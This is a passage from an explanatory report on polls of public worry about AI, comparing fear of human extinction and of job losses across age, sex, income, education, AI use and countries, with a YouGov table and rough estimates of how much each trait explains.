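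Several things could explain the change among young people. Someone looking for a first job in 2026 faces the slowdown in entry-level hiring directly, while a 50-year-old manager may only read about it. Pew also asks about the next 20 years, which cover most of a young person's career but none of a retired person's. And young Americans are more liberal than older ones, so some of the change may be the same one Pew and YouGov found among liberals. To separate age from politics, a pollster would have to compare young conservatives with older conservatives.

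Worry about AI has grown fastest among adults under 30, the age group with the most experience of it, so lack of contact with AI can't be the reason. In March 2026, 73% of them had used AI, compared with 52% of those aged 65 and over.

In Europe, young people have been less worried than their elders, at least about their own work. A survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries, led by Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter in spring 2025, found that people over 30 in every country were more likely than younger people to see generative AI as a threat to their job security. The gap was about ten percentage points in Italy and Austria. Young Americans changed their minds quickly after 2024, so the European result may already be out of date.

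### Fear for humanity and fear for jobs, group by group

YouGov's April 2026 survey used the same scale for both fears, so they can be compared within each group. Everyone answered the question about the end of the human race, and a random two-thirds or so answered the one about "the replacement of human jobs". The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned, with the share very concerned in parentheses.

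| Group | AI ending the human race | AI replacing human jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45% (18%) | 76% (45%) |
| Men | 45% (16%) | 73% (42%) |
| Women | 46% (20%) | 79% (48%) |
| Aged 18–29 | 43% (15%) | 70% (41%) |
| Aged 30–44 | 43% (18%) | 70% (31%) |
| Aged 45–64 | 48% (19%) | 80% (49%) |
| Aged 65 and over | 44% (17%) | 82% (61%) |
| No college degree | 46% (20%) | 76% (48%) |
| College degree | 43% (14%) | 76% (40%) |
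| Family income under $50,000 | 49% (22%) | 74% (50%) |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 44% (14%) | 80% (40%) |
| $100,000 or more | 43% (15%) | 74% (41%) |

Every group was more concerned about jobs than about extinction, by between 25 and 38 points. The jobs question set a lower bar, since AI has already replaced some jobs and the question didn't specify how many would have to be lost. That inflates the gap in every group, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between groups much.

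The gap was smallest among people with family incomes under $50,000. They were also the most likely to be very concerned about the end of humanity (22%, compared with about 15% of everyone else). The Fox poll used different wording and a different kind of sample but showed the same pattern, with 59% of voters in this income group highly concerned about AI taking control. People without a degree were somewhat more likely than graduates to be very concerned about extinction, and Hispanic (27%) and Black Americans (25%) were more likely to be than white Americans (14%). These differences are probably real, though the Black and Hispanic samples had only about 150 people each.

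The gap was widest among people aged 65 and over. Six in ten of them were very concerned about AI replacing jobs, twice the share among people aged 30 to 44, although most of them do not have a job. Their worry is almost entirely for other people, and perhaps many of them are thinking of their children and grandchildren. In Pew's survey they were slightly less likely than others to expect fewer jobs, but people can dread job losses without being sure they will come.

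Age made almost no difference to fear for humanity. YouGov's panel is opt-in, though, so Pew's figures are the better evidence about the young.

Men and women were equally likely to fear that AI would end humanity, but women were more negative about almost everything else. 23% of women expected AI's effects on society to be positive, compared with 39% of men, and 27% of women said AI made them feel scared, compared with 19% of men. Women also worried slightly more about jobs. In another poll from April, 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavorable view of AI, which made them one of the most negative groups (Fox News (2026)).

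The table shows similar levels of concern among graduates and non-graduates, but non-graduates were less sure of their views. When asked about the end of humanity, 22% of people without a degree answered "not sure", compared with 10% of graduates. As a result, only 32% of non-graduates said that they were not concerned, compared with 48% of graduates. The apparent gap by education therefore depends on whether a report gives the concerned or the unconcerned share.

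More information about AI doesn't seem to change people's worry much either. In Travis M.'s study, people who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less concerned than others. He gave a random half of the participants a long description of each danger, with examples, and the other half a single sentence. The average rating was 0.14 points higher with the long descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. Only one participant claimed to know nothing about AI and only ten called themselves experts, so the study can't show whether these findings hold at either extreme.

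### People who use AI and people who don't

The largest differences in the European survey were between people who use generative AI and people who don't. In Britain, 48% of non-users saw it as a threat to their job security, compared with 21% of users, according to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*. In Hungary the figures were 29% and 16%. Differences by class were nearly as large. In Britain, 58% of self-described working-class people saw a threat, compared with 32% of self-described middle- or upper-class people. Differences by sex were smaller, and 41% of British women and 34% of British men saw a threat.

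Stoeckel suggests that getting to know the technology may reduce fear, but says more research is needed. The survey can't show whether it does, because people chose for themselves whether to use AI, and the kind of work they do may explain both their use and their fear. For example, an office manager who saves an hour a day with AI will use it and welcome it, while a warehouse worker has little use for a chatbot at work and may expect only trouble from machines.

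The evidence from American workers is mixed. In the Economic Innovation Group's survey, people who didn't use AI were also more fearful than those who did, but when Hartley and colleagues compared people in similar occupations, those who used AI more were more fearful.

The answer options may have widened the European gap. On average, about a third of respondents saw generative AI as an opportunity, a third as a threat, and a third as both. If the 21% figure excludes users who answered "both", more than 21% of users saw some threat to their jobs.

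### Rich and poor countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of people in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest shares of any country surveyed, compared with 19% in India and 16% in South Korea (Jungco, 2025, *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows*). Across all 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, while a median of 42%, the largest group, were equally concerned and excited.

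A June 2026 poll suggests that people in rich countries are gloomier about AI. The research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. The balance of opinion was most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, Britain and Germany, and most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media (2026) links the pessimism to fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs, and the optimism to hopes for economic growth. This makes sense, because an office worker in Toronto has more to lose to AI than a young Nigerian without a steady job, who may hope it will help him start a business.

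But wealth can't be the whole explanation. South Korea is rich, yet it was the calmest of the countries Jungco mentions. Brazil was among the most optimistic countries in Public First's poll but among the more worried in Pew's. The questions differed, and a Brazilian may expect AI to improve society and still feel uneasy about it in daily life. The samples may have differed too. If Public First surveyed people online, as it did in the United States, then in poorer countries it would have reached mostly educated city dwellers, who have the most to gain from AI.

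Both fears appeared across the 15 countries. Job losses, loss of human control and misuse were among the most common concerns, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

### How much these differences explain

Personal traits only weakly predict how worried someone is about AI. Travis M. used a statistical model to predict each participant's overall concern from 12 traits, including age, sex, education, income, politics, religion and knowledge of AI. Together, the traits explained 8% of the variation between people. Only being a woman and being spiritual made a noticeable difference, and both effects were small. With 12 traits and about 400 people, a model would explain about 3% by chance alone, so the true share is probably nearer 5%.

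Spirituality was also the only trait clearly linked to concern about superintelligence, and that link was weak (a correlation of 0.20). No trait was clearly linked to concern about jobs.

The study dates from 2025, when the parties were level, and politics would probably explain more today. But even YouGov's 17-point gap explains little. If liberals and conservatives are equally numerous, 52.5% of the two groups together are concerned about AI ending humanity, and the share of the variation that ideology explains is

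(0.61 − 0.44)² / 4 ÷ (0.525 × 0.475) ≈ 3%

If you guessed that every liberal was concerned and every conservative was not, you would be right 58.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% if you guessed that everyone was concerned. Almost four in ten liberals are not concerned, and more than four in ten conservatives are.

The country a person lives in can matter more. The same calculation gives about 13% for the United States and South Korea, where 50% and 16% of people, respectively, are more concerned than excited. These countries are near opposite ends of Pew's list, and most pairs would give a much lower figure. Translation may also explain some of the difference, since the Korean word for "concerned" may be stronger or weaker than the English one.
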